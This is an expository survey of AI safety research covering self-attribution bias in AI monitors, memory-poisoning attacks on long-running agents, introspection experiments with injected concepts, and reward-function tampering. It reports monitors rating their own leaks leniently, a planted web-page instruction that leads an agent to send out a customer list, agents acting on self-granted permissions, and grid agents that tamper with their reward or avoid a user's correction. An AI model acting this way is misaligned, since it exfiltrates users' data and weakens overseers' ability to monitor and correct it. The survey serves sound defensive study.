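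When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same formats, the figure stayed at 0.99. The format alone therefore doesn't explain the leniency, and the model must somehow recognise the work as its own. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of other models' actions can thus miss the problem completely. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when it appeared as their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline and as 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Letting a model reason more did not consistently help.

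Self-attribution bias differs from self-preference, a model's tendency to rank its own work above that of others. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models judging medical conversations ranked their own higher than outside judges did. Self-preference could arise because a model rates a certain style highly, whereas in self-attribution bias the action stays the same and only its place in the conversation changes. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) similarly changed only the role tag on a wrong claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", and this affected whether models pointed out the error.

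Studies differ on whether telling a model that it wrote something has the same effect. Khullar and colleagues found that such statements typically changed ratings by less than half a point out of ten. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten models gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as someone else's. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that seven models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often, on average, when a counterargument was labelled as their own earlier reasoning. A label may therefore have a modest effect of its own. If so, an outsider could influence a model by lying about who wrote something.

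The simplest precaution is to copy the action into a new conversation and have the model judge it there as a user's message. This takes more computation, because the model can't reuse what it computed in the original conversation. Khullar and colleagues tested mostly short exchanges, so it is unclear how large the bias becomes over a long task, when an agent can see hundreds of its own earlier actions.

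## Keeping an agent's memory separate from outside content

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so agents that work for weeks save notes outside the model. Software later copies some of these notes into new conversations. Within a conversation, role tags mark where each piece of text came from, although models often judge the source by style instead. A note can lose that information altogether, because summaries tend to leave out who said what.

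### How outside content becomes the agent's own

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex store instruction files, tool results and summaries of long conversations, as Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues explain in *ClawMMU* (2026). The agent writes a note about something it has read or done. When a later request arrives, the software retrieves the notes closest in meaning to the request, and the agent acts on them by answering or by using a tool, for example to pay an invoice.

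*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a web page while researching a task. The page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever anyone mentions backups. The agent rewrites the page in its own words and saves the result, so the stranger's instruction now reads like the agent's own. Weeks later, a user asks about backups, the software retrieves the note, and the agent sends the list.

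This can happen without an attacker. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Memory Becomes Authority* that a user's statement and an unconfirmed report can both become the note "The user lives in Seattle", although only the user's statement should let the agent change the user's profile. They tested seven methods of writing notes, each with seven models, using claims from sources that could not authorise the later action. On average, the models left the claim out in 74.0% of cases, kept it with its source in 8.2%, and gave it more authority than its source had in 17.8%. About two thirds of the claims that reached memory were therefore given too much authority.

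Zhan and colleagues then gave models notes without their sources. The models took the action 50.3% of the time when nobody had authorised it and 49.4% when the user had. When nobody had authorised the action, naming the source in the note's text reduced the rate only to 40.5%, while a separate label stating what the note could authorise reduced it to 5.8%.

Forged records of an agent's past reasoning can also pass as genuine, as Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues found in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026).

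An agent can give itself permission by mistake. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, had models keep structured records of permissions as they changed in ordinary business messages. The records showed permission for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. Other models acted on these false permissions in 99.0% of trials, but in only 1 of 390 after the researchers corrected the records. When the messages included the agent's log of its own actions, the models created 171 permission records that cited only that log, compared with four when neutral text replaced it.

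### Recording the origin of a note

Louck argues that an attacker can defeat both defences that inspect what a memory note says and defences that trace which earlier text it came from. The agent's own summary can hide the source, a trusted tool can repeat the attacker's text, and several planted notes can appear to confirm one another.

Louck's alternative puts a monitor, a program outside the model, in control of memory and tool calls. It follows four rules:

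1. The monitor records each note's origin when the agent writes it, using the channel that delivered the content and never the content itself. The user and approved tools can justify a consequential action, such as a payment. The agent's own notes can only inform its answers, and outside content has no authority to act.
2. Anything derived from untrusted content is also untrusted, including a summary by the agent or the output of a trusted tool that received the content.
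3. An untrusted value can support a consequential action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action. Each approval works once.
4. The monitor records its decisions in a log that reveals later changes.

The web page in the example arrives through the browser, so the monitor marks it as untrusted. The agent's summary inherits that status, even though the agent wrote it. When the user mentions backups weeks later, the agent can still read the note and propose sending the customer list. The monitor then finds that the address came from an untrusted note and looks for two trusted sources that confirm it. It finds none, so it blocks the action unless the user approves it. Ten more web pages with the same address would not change this, because they would also be untrusted. If the address really belonged to the company's backup service, two independent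 company records could confirm it and the agent could go ahead.

The log uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short value that changes unpredictably when the data changes. Each entry's hash also depends on the one before it:

hash_n = H(hash_n−1, entry_n)

Changing entry 40 of 100 therefore breaks the chain from that point on. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate the last 61 hashes, so someone has to keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. The chain also doesn't make an entry true. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that such formats show whether an entry has changed, but not whether its content is harmful. In the warehouse, a chained log would show that an old delivery record had been altered by a thief, but it would also preserve a false record of a delivery that the robot had only planned.

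The second rule belongs to information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and follows them through a program. Kenneth Biba described a version in 1977 in which anything that reads untrusted data becomes untrusted. The drawback is that labels spread. When Zhan and colleagues gave every note the lowest authority of any source in the conversation, unauthorised and authorised actions both fell to 5.1%. *AgentKernel* (2026) therefore tracks labels for each memory item, so one bad page doesn't taint a whole session.

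### What Louck proved and tested

Louck ranks authority in three levels, untrusted < agent < trusted. A defence D assigns a level D(x) to each note x. It is malleable if an attacker can find a disguise τ that raises this level without genuine approval:

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

There are three theorems:

- Any defence that decides from a note's content, or from a record of derivation that depends on the content, is malleable and allows an unauthorised action.
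- Without recording origin at the time of writing, an unauthorised action is possible.
- Recording origin and requiring two trusted sources or a fresh user approval is enough to prevent unauthorised actions.

These theorems apply to a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two sources. For the third theorem, a program checked all 3,270 states the model could reach. The program also checked that no single step could turn a safe state into an unsafe one, and Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of notes and sessions.

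The benchmark covers eight language models and 12 fields, including payroll and healthcare. It compares the design with a content check, a record of derivation, and information-flow rules that assume memory is clean:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeed | Disguised attacks that succeed | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| **Content check** | 0% | 68% | 100% |
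| **Record of derivation** | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| **Rules that assume clean memory** | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| **Louck's design** | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The zeros are not very surprising, because the monitor refuses these actions by rule, whatever the model proposes. The last column matters more, since a monitor that blocked everything would also stop every attack. But that column covers only legitimate actions that two trusted sources had confirmed. Unconfirmed actions based on outside content always needed the user's approval, and nobody has measured how often this would happen in practice. A user who receives many such requests may start approving them without reading them.

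All of this assumes the monitor labels channels correctly. Authenticated connections or signed tool responses can show which tool sent a message, but not whether an intruder controls the tool. Louck argues that requiring two sources limits the damage from one compromised tool, which is true when the tool confirms a value from an untrusted note. But the published rule requires confirmation only for untrusted values, so a false payment address directly from a compromised trusted tool would pass without a second source.

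### False memories that contain no instruction

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested plain false statements using LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answers to questions are hidden in long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, Karunanidhi added three short exchanges that gave a wrong answer, such as that the user had 15 playlists when the true number was 20. These 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the stored text, yet accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300.

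A content filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test rejected none of the false memories. Nothing in the sentence about playlists shows that the number is wrong, so the filter had little basis for rejecting it.

The memory system also favoured trusted sources when it ranked notes. Leaving out terms that don't matter here, its score was:

score = 0.60 × similarity + 0.15 × trust

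Similarity measures how closely a note matches the question. Trust is 0.7 for the user's conversations and 0 for outside content, so it can help a genuine note overcome a similarity gap of at most 0.15 × 0.7 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175. The false notes reused the wording of the questions, and their similarity was 0.32 higher. For example, a genuine note with a similarity of 0.50 would score 0.405, and a false one with a similarity of 0.82 would score 0.492 and rank first. Accuracy with this ranking was 0.317, statistically indistinguishable from accuracy with no defence.

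Changing the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust raised accuracy to 0.475. In the same example, the genuine note would now score higher, 0.470 to 0.369. But these weights exclude nearly all outside content, including content the agent needs. When Karunanidhi marked the genuine answers as untrusted and added no false ones, the new ranking reduced accuracy from 0.858 to 0.042. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved notes that can come from untrusted sources, but has not tested this.

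Louck's zero and Karunanidhi's large loss are compatible because Louck restricts actions, while Karunanidhi measures what the agent comes to believe. An agent under Louck's monitor could still tell the user that there are 15 playlists, because answering a question is not a consequential action and Louck explicitly excludes such answers from the guarantee. The two defences also complement each other, since Karunanidhi assumes that attackers cannot change a note's trust label, and Louck's design is meant to ensure this.

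A false belief can still affect an agent's actions even when every value in its tool calls comes from a trusted source. Suppose a planted note claims that the warehouse's usual supplier has closed, and the agent cancels its next order. The order number and the supplier's address come from trusted records, so a check on those values would find nothing wrong. Hu and colleagues accept this limit in their design, which checks the source of each value in a tool call but doesn't guarantee that the model chooses the right call.

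In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) hide untrusted notes from the agent, which receives only a reference to each note until a user or a checking model confirms the note's exact content. They give a computer-checked proof, for a single user's memory and runs of any length, that hidden notes can influence the agent only through what the confirmation screen displays. However, if someone confirms a false statement, it still becomes available to the agent as trusted.

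### Memories that should no longer apply

A note can come from a trustworthy source and still be out of date. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems old company policies and the ones that replaced them. One old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. Many systems keep old policies and mark them as revoked so that people can consult the history.

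Two of the systems returned the revoked policy together with its revoked status, one by default and the other only after the researchers changed a setting. Both ranked it above its replacement. But the agent received only the text of the two policies, with nothing to show which was current, and it took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). Telling the agent to ignore superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, while removing revoked records before the agent saw them lowered it to zero.

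Checking origin doesn't help here, because the old policy did come from the company. Cerruti and colleagues found a similar limit when they kept only permission records whose cited sources all had the authority to grant them. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%. Some of the remaining records cited the right person but misstated what that person had allowed, or missed a later revocation.

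An agent can also keep acting on a revoked policy because of its own notes. Shen and colleagues stored an agent's unsafe decision as a new record and then filtered out the revoked policy behind it. In later tasks, agents still took the unsafe action in 71.6% to 83.1% of runs, because the stored decision still counted as current. The rate was 7.5% to 12.8% when the decision went through the memory system's ordinary processing, which discarded most such records.

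Hu and colleagues propose giving every stored item a counter that increases when its owner revokes it. Each note records the counters of everything it came from. If an agent summarises an invoice whose counter is 0, and the owner later reports the invoice as forged, the invoice's counter becomes 1. The 0 recorded in the summary no longer matches, so the summary becomes invalid. A decision based on a revoked policy would become invalid in the same way, provided the software had recorded the policy as a source of that decision. They have not yet built this system, and it would not reverse a payment that the agent made before the revocation.

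## Whether language models can report their own internal states

Software can record which channel delivered a note, but the activations inside a language model carry no such record. People who want to know why a model gave an answer, or whether someone interfered with the model, often ask the model itself. Its reply is useful only if it depends on what happened inside the model.

### What counts as introspection

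A model's report about its internal state counts as introspection if the state itself causes the report and the model does not infer it from outside evidence. A report can be correct without meeting these conditions. Suppose the delivery robot announces every noon that its battery is half full. It is usually right, because half a day's work uses about half the charge, but it would announce the same thing even if the battery were empty. To find out whether the robot reads its battery, someone has to change the charge and see whether the announcement changes.

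In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic applies this idea to language models. A model that describes itself as a language model is right, but perhaps only because training taught it that description. Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate and must depend causally on the state it describes. The influence must also stay inside the model, so a model that reads its own strange replies and concludes that someone has manipulated it doesn't qualify. Finally, the model must represent internally that it is in that state. A model can fail this condition if a researcher stimulates the concept of love and asks what it is thinking about, because it may answer "love" only because that word has become more likely. Lindsey has indirect evidence that models meet this last condition but does not demonstrate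 it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider the last condition essential. They point out that a simple rule could flag altered activations whenever a certain number passed a threshold, and so detect interference reliably without representing anything about the model's thoughts. An agent that only needs a tamper alarm could use such a rule, so the causal condition matters more for that purpose.

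### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment changes a model's activations and tests whether its report changes too:

1. Record the activations at one layer while the model reads a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The difference is a vector, v, that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations.
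3. Add the vector while the model reads the question and answers it, so that the activations h become h + αv, where α is the strength.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Without the last requirement, a model could succeed by inferring the injection from its own repeated mentions of the concept.

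Lindsey tested nine Claude models on 50 words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded most often, in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. The other models succeeded less often, and their success rates did not closely follow their general ability. None of the nine reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Variants trained to avoid refusals sometimes gave many false alarms, and base models did no better than chance.

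Injection worked best in Opus 4.1 at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, with strengths of 2 and 4. The model often missed weaker injections, while stronger ones took over its answers or made them incoherent. Sometimes it denied an injection that was plainly affecting it. For example, with the vector for "ocean", it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." It was best at detecting abstract concepts such as justice and betrayal.

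The model also needed an explanation of what to look for, which an attacker would not normally give. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

A further test injected a word while the model read an unrelated sentence. All nine models could both name the injected word as their "thought" and copy the sentence correctly more often than chance. A model therefore doesn't necessarily mistake an injected concept for text it has read.

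### Making inserted text seem intended

Lindsey also tested whether models use earlier internal states to recognise a prefill, which is text that someone else inserts as the model's response. Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in a random answer, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually apologised and called it an accident.

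Lindsey then repeated the trial with the vector for bread added to the activations on the sentence, before the inserted answer. Opus 4.1 became significantly less likely to apologise, and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Lindsey also injected an unrelated word to control for interference in general. Injecting bread only after the answer did not have the same effect, so the model must compare the answer with activations from before it. G. and Lindsey found that such explicit reports rely on a different mechanism from the one behind the drop in entropy on a model's own text.

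The most effective layer in this experiment was just past the middle of Opus 4.1. The layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no such effect, so the model probably uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. The experiment also shows that someone who can edit a model's activations can forge its intention, much as an intruder can change a robot's motor command before the robot copies it.

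### Bias, guessing and a sense of anomaly

Lindsey tested whether injection just makes a model more likely to answer yes, and found no such increase on unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B reported 31.7%, counting only coherent answers. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 control trials, and Llama gave none in 50. Injection also rarely changed the models' answers to simple questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole.

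Injection did change the models' answers to questions that resembled the experiment. When Qwen was told that a researcher might make it feel hands, it reported feeling them in 29% of trials at one setting. In 16.3%, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. At some early layers, it reported injections into itself more often than it made any of these false claims, which Lederman and Mahowald first interpreted as evidence of direct access. They lost confidence in this when longer questions about Qwen itself also produced few reports, because question length could explain much of the difference. Their controls therefore rule out a general bias towards answering yes, but not a bias towards yes on this particular kind of question.

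In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues provide other evidence against a simple yes-bias. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors, then its opposite. If detection depended on a single direction that pushed the model toward "yes", the opposite direction should have pushed it toward "no", but both triggered a report in 23.3% of pairs.

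Asking a model where its activations were changed avoids yes-or-no answers. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations on one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one. The base model was right 89.6% of the time when they altered the first layer and 37.7% when they altered a later one, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a simple classifier could find the altered sentence from the activations 37.2% of the time even before the model had received any training. Because the change leaves traces that are easy to find, a model can locate it without a general ability to inspect its own processing.

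A model might also guess from its own output that a concept had been injected. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) ruled this out by injecting a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed a fixed opening exchange, then removing the injection before asking about it. The text was the same in every trial, so only the stored results of earlier processing could reveal the injection. The model's probability of answering yes was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. When the prompt included a document explaining how such introspection could work, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. Injecting random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

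The hardest explanation to exclude is that the models only sense that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often called this an injected thought. Even when they could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and no interference, they could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Successful detection in the original experiment is therefore not enough to show that they recognise changes to their activations as such, although this doesn't prove that they cannot introspect. An agent that only senses that something is unusual might not know whether someone had edited its activations or sent it a strange message.

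Lederman and Mahowald likewise found that models often detect an injection without knowing its content. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". When the injection stopped before the answer began, detection was almost unchanged, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in the middle or later layers. Wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones took up to about 43 words on average. The correct guesses may therefore come from the injection continuing to push the answer towards the concept, rather than from the model recognising the concept at the start.

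Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did find information about which concept had been injected. Given a list of nine concepts, their model's late layers favoured the right one 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injected concept may become more likely without the model recognising it as injected. That objection seems right for the identification test, because a model can choose the most active concept from a list without knowing why it is active.

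Training can produce much better detection, but it may be a narrower skill. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% correctly, with no false alarms on unaltered inputs. Another model detected at least 64% of vectors built by other methods when they pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, and below 10% otherwise. It also correctly ignored random noise 94% of the time. It therefore doesn't detect anomalies in general, and an attacker could evade it by choosing an unfamiliar direction. Detecting injections also didn't help models resist them. When a vector pushed them towards a particular wrong answer, five trained models gave that answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than their original versions, partly because they stayed fluent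 at injection strengths that made the originals incoherent.

### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

Another approach tests whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural evidence lacks. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. The first model's predictions were more accurate, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which suggests that it used information the records did not contain.

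The first model may have made its predictions by simulating its answer to the hypothetical question, as a person might imagine eating a meal to predict whether they would enjoy it. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, but they don't accept that it would show a model monitoring its own states. Lindsey prefers to call it self-modelling, because the prediction is about what the model would do, not what is happening inside it now.

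Song and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They compared models' judgments of sentences, such as whether they were grammatical, with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. If a model had privileged access, its judgments should match its own probabilities better than another model's. They did not, beyond what similarity between models would explain. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), similarity accounted for most of the apparent advantage of a model over others in predicting itself. A close relative of a model can predict it fairly well, and the model is even more similar to itself, so it could have an advantage without privileged access.

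The results are compatible, because Binder and colleagues trained their model for self-prediction and tested a different kind of knowledge. But the similarity explanation could also account for part of the advantage they found, since the second model had records of the first model's behavior but didn't represent the world in the same way.

A task can also appear to require privileged access when it doesn't. In one earlier experiment, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier matched or beat the models using only representations of the input words from before the model had processed them in context. When they made the labels arbitrary, so that the meaning of the text no longer helped, Llama's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label. The model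 had probably been relying on the text rather than on its activations.

### How training changes the report

A self-report is a channel too, and training can change it without changing the state it describes. Macar and colleagues compared three versions of Gemma 3 27B with injections of the same strength. In the third, they disabled the internal direction behind refusals:

| Version | Injections reported | False alarms |
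|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | About 40% | 42.3% |
| **Trained assistant** | 10.8% | 0% |
| **Assistant with refusals disabled** | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model outputs "yes" about equally often with and without an injection, so its answers don't indicate whether one occurred. Training made the assistant's reports informative but also suppressed many correct ones, perhaps because it trained the assistant to deny having thoughts. OLMo first distinguished the two cases reliably during training on which of two replies people preferred, not during training to imitate example replies.

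Macar and colleagues traced part of the mechanism in Gemma. Features in the later layers promote "no" by default, and an injection activates earlier features that suppress them. Resetting the later features to their normal values during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw a similar conflict in Qwen, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% in some late layers and then fell sharply before the output. The explanatory document made Qwen more accurate but reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so a model's report can depend heavily on what it has just read about itself.

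An internal state can affect a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injected pain states that changed how models behaved and that a classifier could detect where the answer formed. The paper found that models reported these states no more often than in matched controls, except for one excess of 2.2 percentage points. However, training could teach a model to name the states without error.

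A model trained to report its internal states can give accurate reports without reading those states. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report a single internal value, such as the activation of one neuron on one word. The reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers replaced the value, reports about later layers mostly did not change to match, except near the end of the text. The models had learned to estimate the value from other information that usually accompanied it, like the robot that estimates its battery charge from the time of day. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass.

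Their remedy is to replace the value during training too, and to reward the model for reporting the replacement. It minimises:

L = w × L_natural + (1 − w) × L_replaced + β × L_drift

L_natural is the error on ordinary values and L_replaced is the error on replaced ones. L_drift measures how far training has changed the model's normal predictions, and w and β set the balance between the terms. If a neuron normally has the value 2 and the researchers set it to 7, the loss penalises a model that still reports 2. Training with this loss removed most of the bypass and improved reports on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill carried over to other positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers left out of training.

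### What introspection could reveal about a faulty sensor

Suppose a language model plans the robot's deliveries and reports that the shelf is full. It may have relied on the camera, an old log entry or an instruction that the shelf is normally full by noon. If the model could reliably report which it used, the manager would know what to check. A manager who found a photograph taped over the lens could then discard only the conclusions that depended on the camera. The model might also be able to report that someone had altered its activations after it received the camera image.

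A language model could not tell by introspection alone that its sensor was showing it a photograph of a parcel instead of a real parcel on the shelf. A convincing photograph produces much the same activations as a real parcel, so an accurate report of those activations would still describe a parcel. Introspection can help check how the model gets from the sensor's image to its answer, but not whether that image matches what is on the shelf.

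The robot may also gain from giving a false report. Training that rewards uninterrupted deliveries reinforces reports that the camera is fine, whether or not the robot's internal states support them. Lindsey warns that better introspection could help a model conceal goals that differ from its developers'. Designers can look for signs of tampering in the model's activations instead of relying on its answer.

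Even if a model reports tampering honestly, its alarms are reliable only if its false-alarm rate is very low. Suppose someone tampers with the model's activations on 1% of occasions and the model reports 20% of these cases, roughly the success rate of Opus 4.1. When the model reports nothing, the chance of tampering falls only from 1% to about 0.8%. A model that raises no false alarms in 100 control trials could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 3%, and at that rate only 6% of its alarms would be real. At a rate of 0.1%, about 67% would be real, but establishing a rate that low would take about 3,000 control trials without a false alarm.

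## Agents that can change their own reward function

A trained agent usually has an incentive to give a false report about itself only if the report earns it reward. But the reward also reaches the agent through a channel, which an embedded agent may be able to change. If the delivery robot can edit the program that counts its parcels, it can score 100 points even when the shelf is empty.

Reward-function tampering occurs when an agent improperly influences the code or parameters that define its reward, or the feedback that trains them. Misleading a camera is a separate problem.

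### Paths from action to reward

A causal influence diagram shows which variables in a decision problem can affect which others. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one variable can influence another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. The robot's diagram includes these two chains:

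action → parcels on the shelf → picture → reward

action → counting program → reward

An agent can have a motive to control a variable only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from the agent's action to its reward. The robot can have a motive to control the shelf, the picture and the counting program. It has no motive to control the weather, even if storms delay the lorries and reduce its reward, because no path leads from its actions to the weather. It also has no motive to change the colour of its casing if the colour doesn't affect its reward.

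*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves this rule for problems with a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy. It also proves that the arrows alone can't support a stricter rule, because any diagram with such a path fits some problem in which the agent does have the motive. In one example, a program picks posts for a user and scores a point for each click. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the program may have a motive to change those opinions. In an example about students, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) finds that a motive to change class attendance or test results is possible, but a motive to change illness is not.

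An arrow in the diagram means only that one thing can influence another. If the counting program already gave every picture the highest score, the robot would gain nothing by editing the program, but the diagram would look the same. Diagrams can therefore be used to rule out a motive, but not to prove that one exists.

If a variable affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent can have an incentive to change it only to make it more informative. For example, if a shelf label matters only because the robot reads it, the robot might gain by shining a lamp on the label, but rewriting it would only mislead the robot.

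### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, apply these rules to a small grid. An agent moves from square to square and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. At each step the agent observes this reward:

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

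The two parameters, written Θ, are each +1 or −1. Each has its own square in the grid, and its sign switches whenever the agent steps there. Both start with the wrong sign, so the agent gains a point for rocks and loses one for diamonds. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both parameters. That square is on the agent's way to the rocks, but the agent can walk around it. The designer is counting on the agent not to avoid the user and not to step on the parameter squares.

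The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. The reward per step depends on what is in the goal area and on the parameters:

| Parameters | Two rocks | One diamond | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start (rocks +1, diamonds −1)** | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| **After the user's correction (rocks −1, diamonds +1)** | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| **Both +1** | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The user's correction produces the intended reward, so the middle row shows the true value of each outcome. A standard reinforcement-learning agent looks for the highest number anywhere in the table. It walks around the user, steps once on the diamond parameter's square, and pushes everything into the goal area. Its observed reward is then 3 per step, while the intended reward is −1. This behavior follows the diagram's path from action to parameters to reward.

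The rules of the grid don't mark this as tampering. To the agent, a parameter square is just another square that affects its score. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering by the conditions the designer relied on, and someone has to specify which part of the world is the reward function before anyone can say an agent has tampered with it. If an accident changed a parameter, the agent would have a reason to undo the change only if it lowered the agent's reward.

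Some animals and software agents already have ways to tamper with their own reward. In a 1954 experiment, rats pressed a button to stimulate their brain's pleasure centre through an electrode, and neglected food and sleep. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right moves, so a capable agent could in principle set its own score. Everitt and colleagues also imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and learns to write its own updates.

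### Judging the future by the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. In his solution, the agent judges imagined futures by its current reward function. At step k, it maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), rather than R(S_t; Θ_t), over future steps t, where S_t is the state of the world. In the grid, an agent with the starting parameters assigns a value of 1 to a goal area containing all three objects, even if it plans to set both parameters to +1 first.

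This removes the direct path from later parameters to reward, but leaves an indirect one:

action → later parameters → later actions → later state → reward

At the next step, the agent will judge its options by the reward function it has then, so changing that function's parameters changes what the agent will do. Everitt and colleagues compare an agent that plans for this effect with one that ignores it.

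The agent that plans for it works out what each change would lead to, and values the result by the first row of the table:

- If it meets the user, it will later gather the diamond, which is worth −1.
- If it sets both parameters to +1, it will later gather everything, which is worth 1.
- If it leaves the parameters alone and avoids the user, it will gather two rocks, which are worth 2.

The agent therefore protects its reward function, even though the function is wrong. It receives an intended reward of −2 per step, worse than the −1 received by the standard agent that tampered. Its behavior fits Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that agents with goals would generally try to preserve them.

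The other agent plans as if it will use its current reward function at every later step, so its plan is worth 2 whether or not it meets the user. It takes the direct route to the rocks, which crosses the user's square. The user corrects the parameters, and from the next step the agent uses the corrected function and gathers the diamond, as intended. If the correction came later, the agent might already have pushed a rock into the goal area and would have to remove it.

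This indifferent agent does not seek out the user, and its success depends partly on the layout of the grid. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would go straight to the rocks and never receive the correction. If a parameter square lay on its shortest route, the agent would walk over the square and flip the sign. It would also do nothing to stop an intruder from changing the parameters. The protective agent would try to stop the intruder and prevent accidents, but it would also resist the user, because nothing in the diagram distinguishes a legitimate change from any other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two agents depends on whether it matters more to guard the reward function against accidents or to let the user change it.

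A designer may create one of these agents unintentionally through the choice of learning algorithm. Q-learning values an action by assuming that the agent will take the best available actions afterwards. SARSA, a related algorithm, uses the actions the agent actually takes next. The analysis suggests that Q-learning may naturally produce indifferent agents and that some forms of SARSA may produce protective ones.

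Neither result holds without assumptions, and each assumption can fail:

1. The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can read it. Suppose other warehouse robots give way only to robots whose reward function penalises collisions. A robot could then gain by adding such a penalty, even if its current function gives no weight to collisions.
2. The reward function reveals nothing about how the world will develop. This fails if the user's reaction to a change gives something away. A protective agent might spoil one of its parameters to find out whether the user is close enough to repair it. The indifferent agent doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as if it will never look at its later reward functions.
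3. The reward for a future step depends on the state of the world at that step and not on the reward function in force then. This fails if a designer writes "keep the reported score high" into the current function. Judged by that function, a future with a rewritten counter is a good one, and the motive to tamper returns.

### Learning what the user wants

An agent can also treat the intended reward as an unknown fact about the user and try to learn it. It then uses the parameters in the grid, or anything else the user provides, only as evidence about that fact. Changing the evidence doesn't change the fact, so the agent cannot tamper with the reward function it is trying to maximise.

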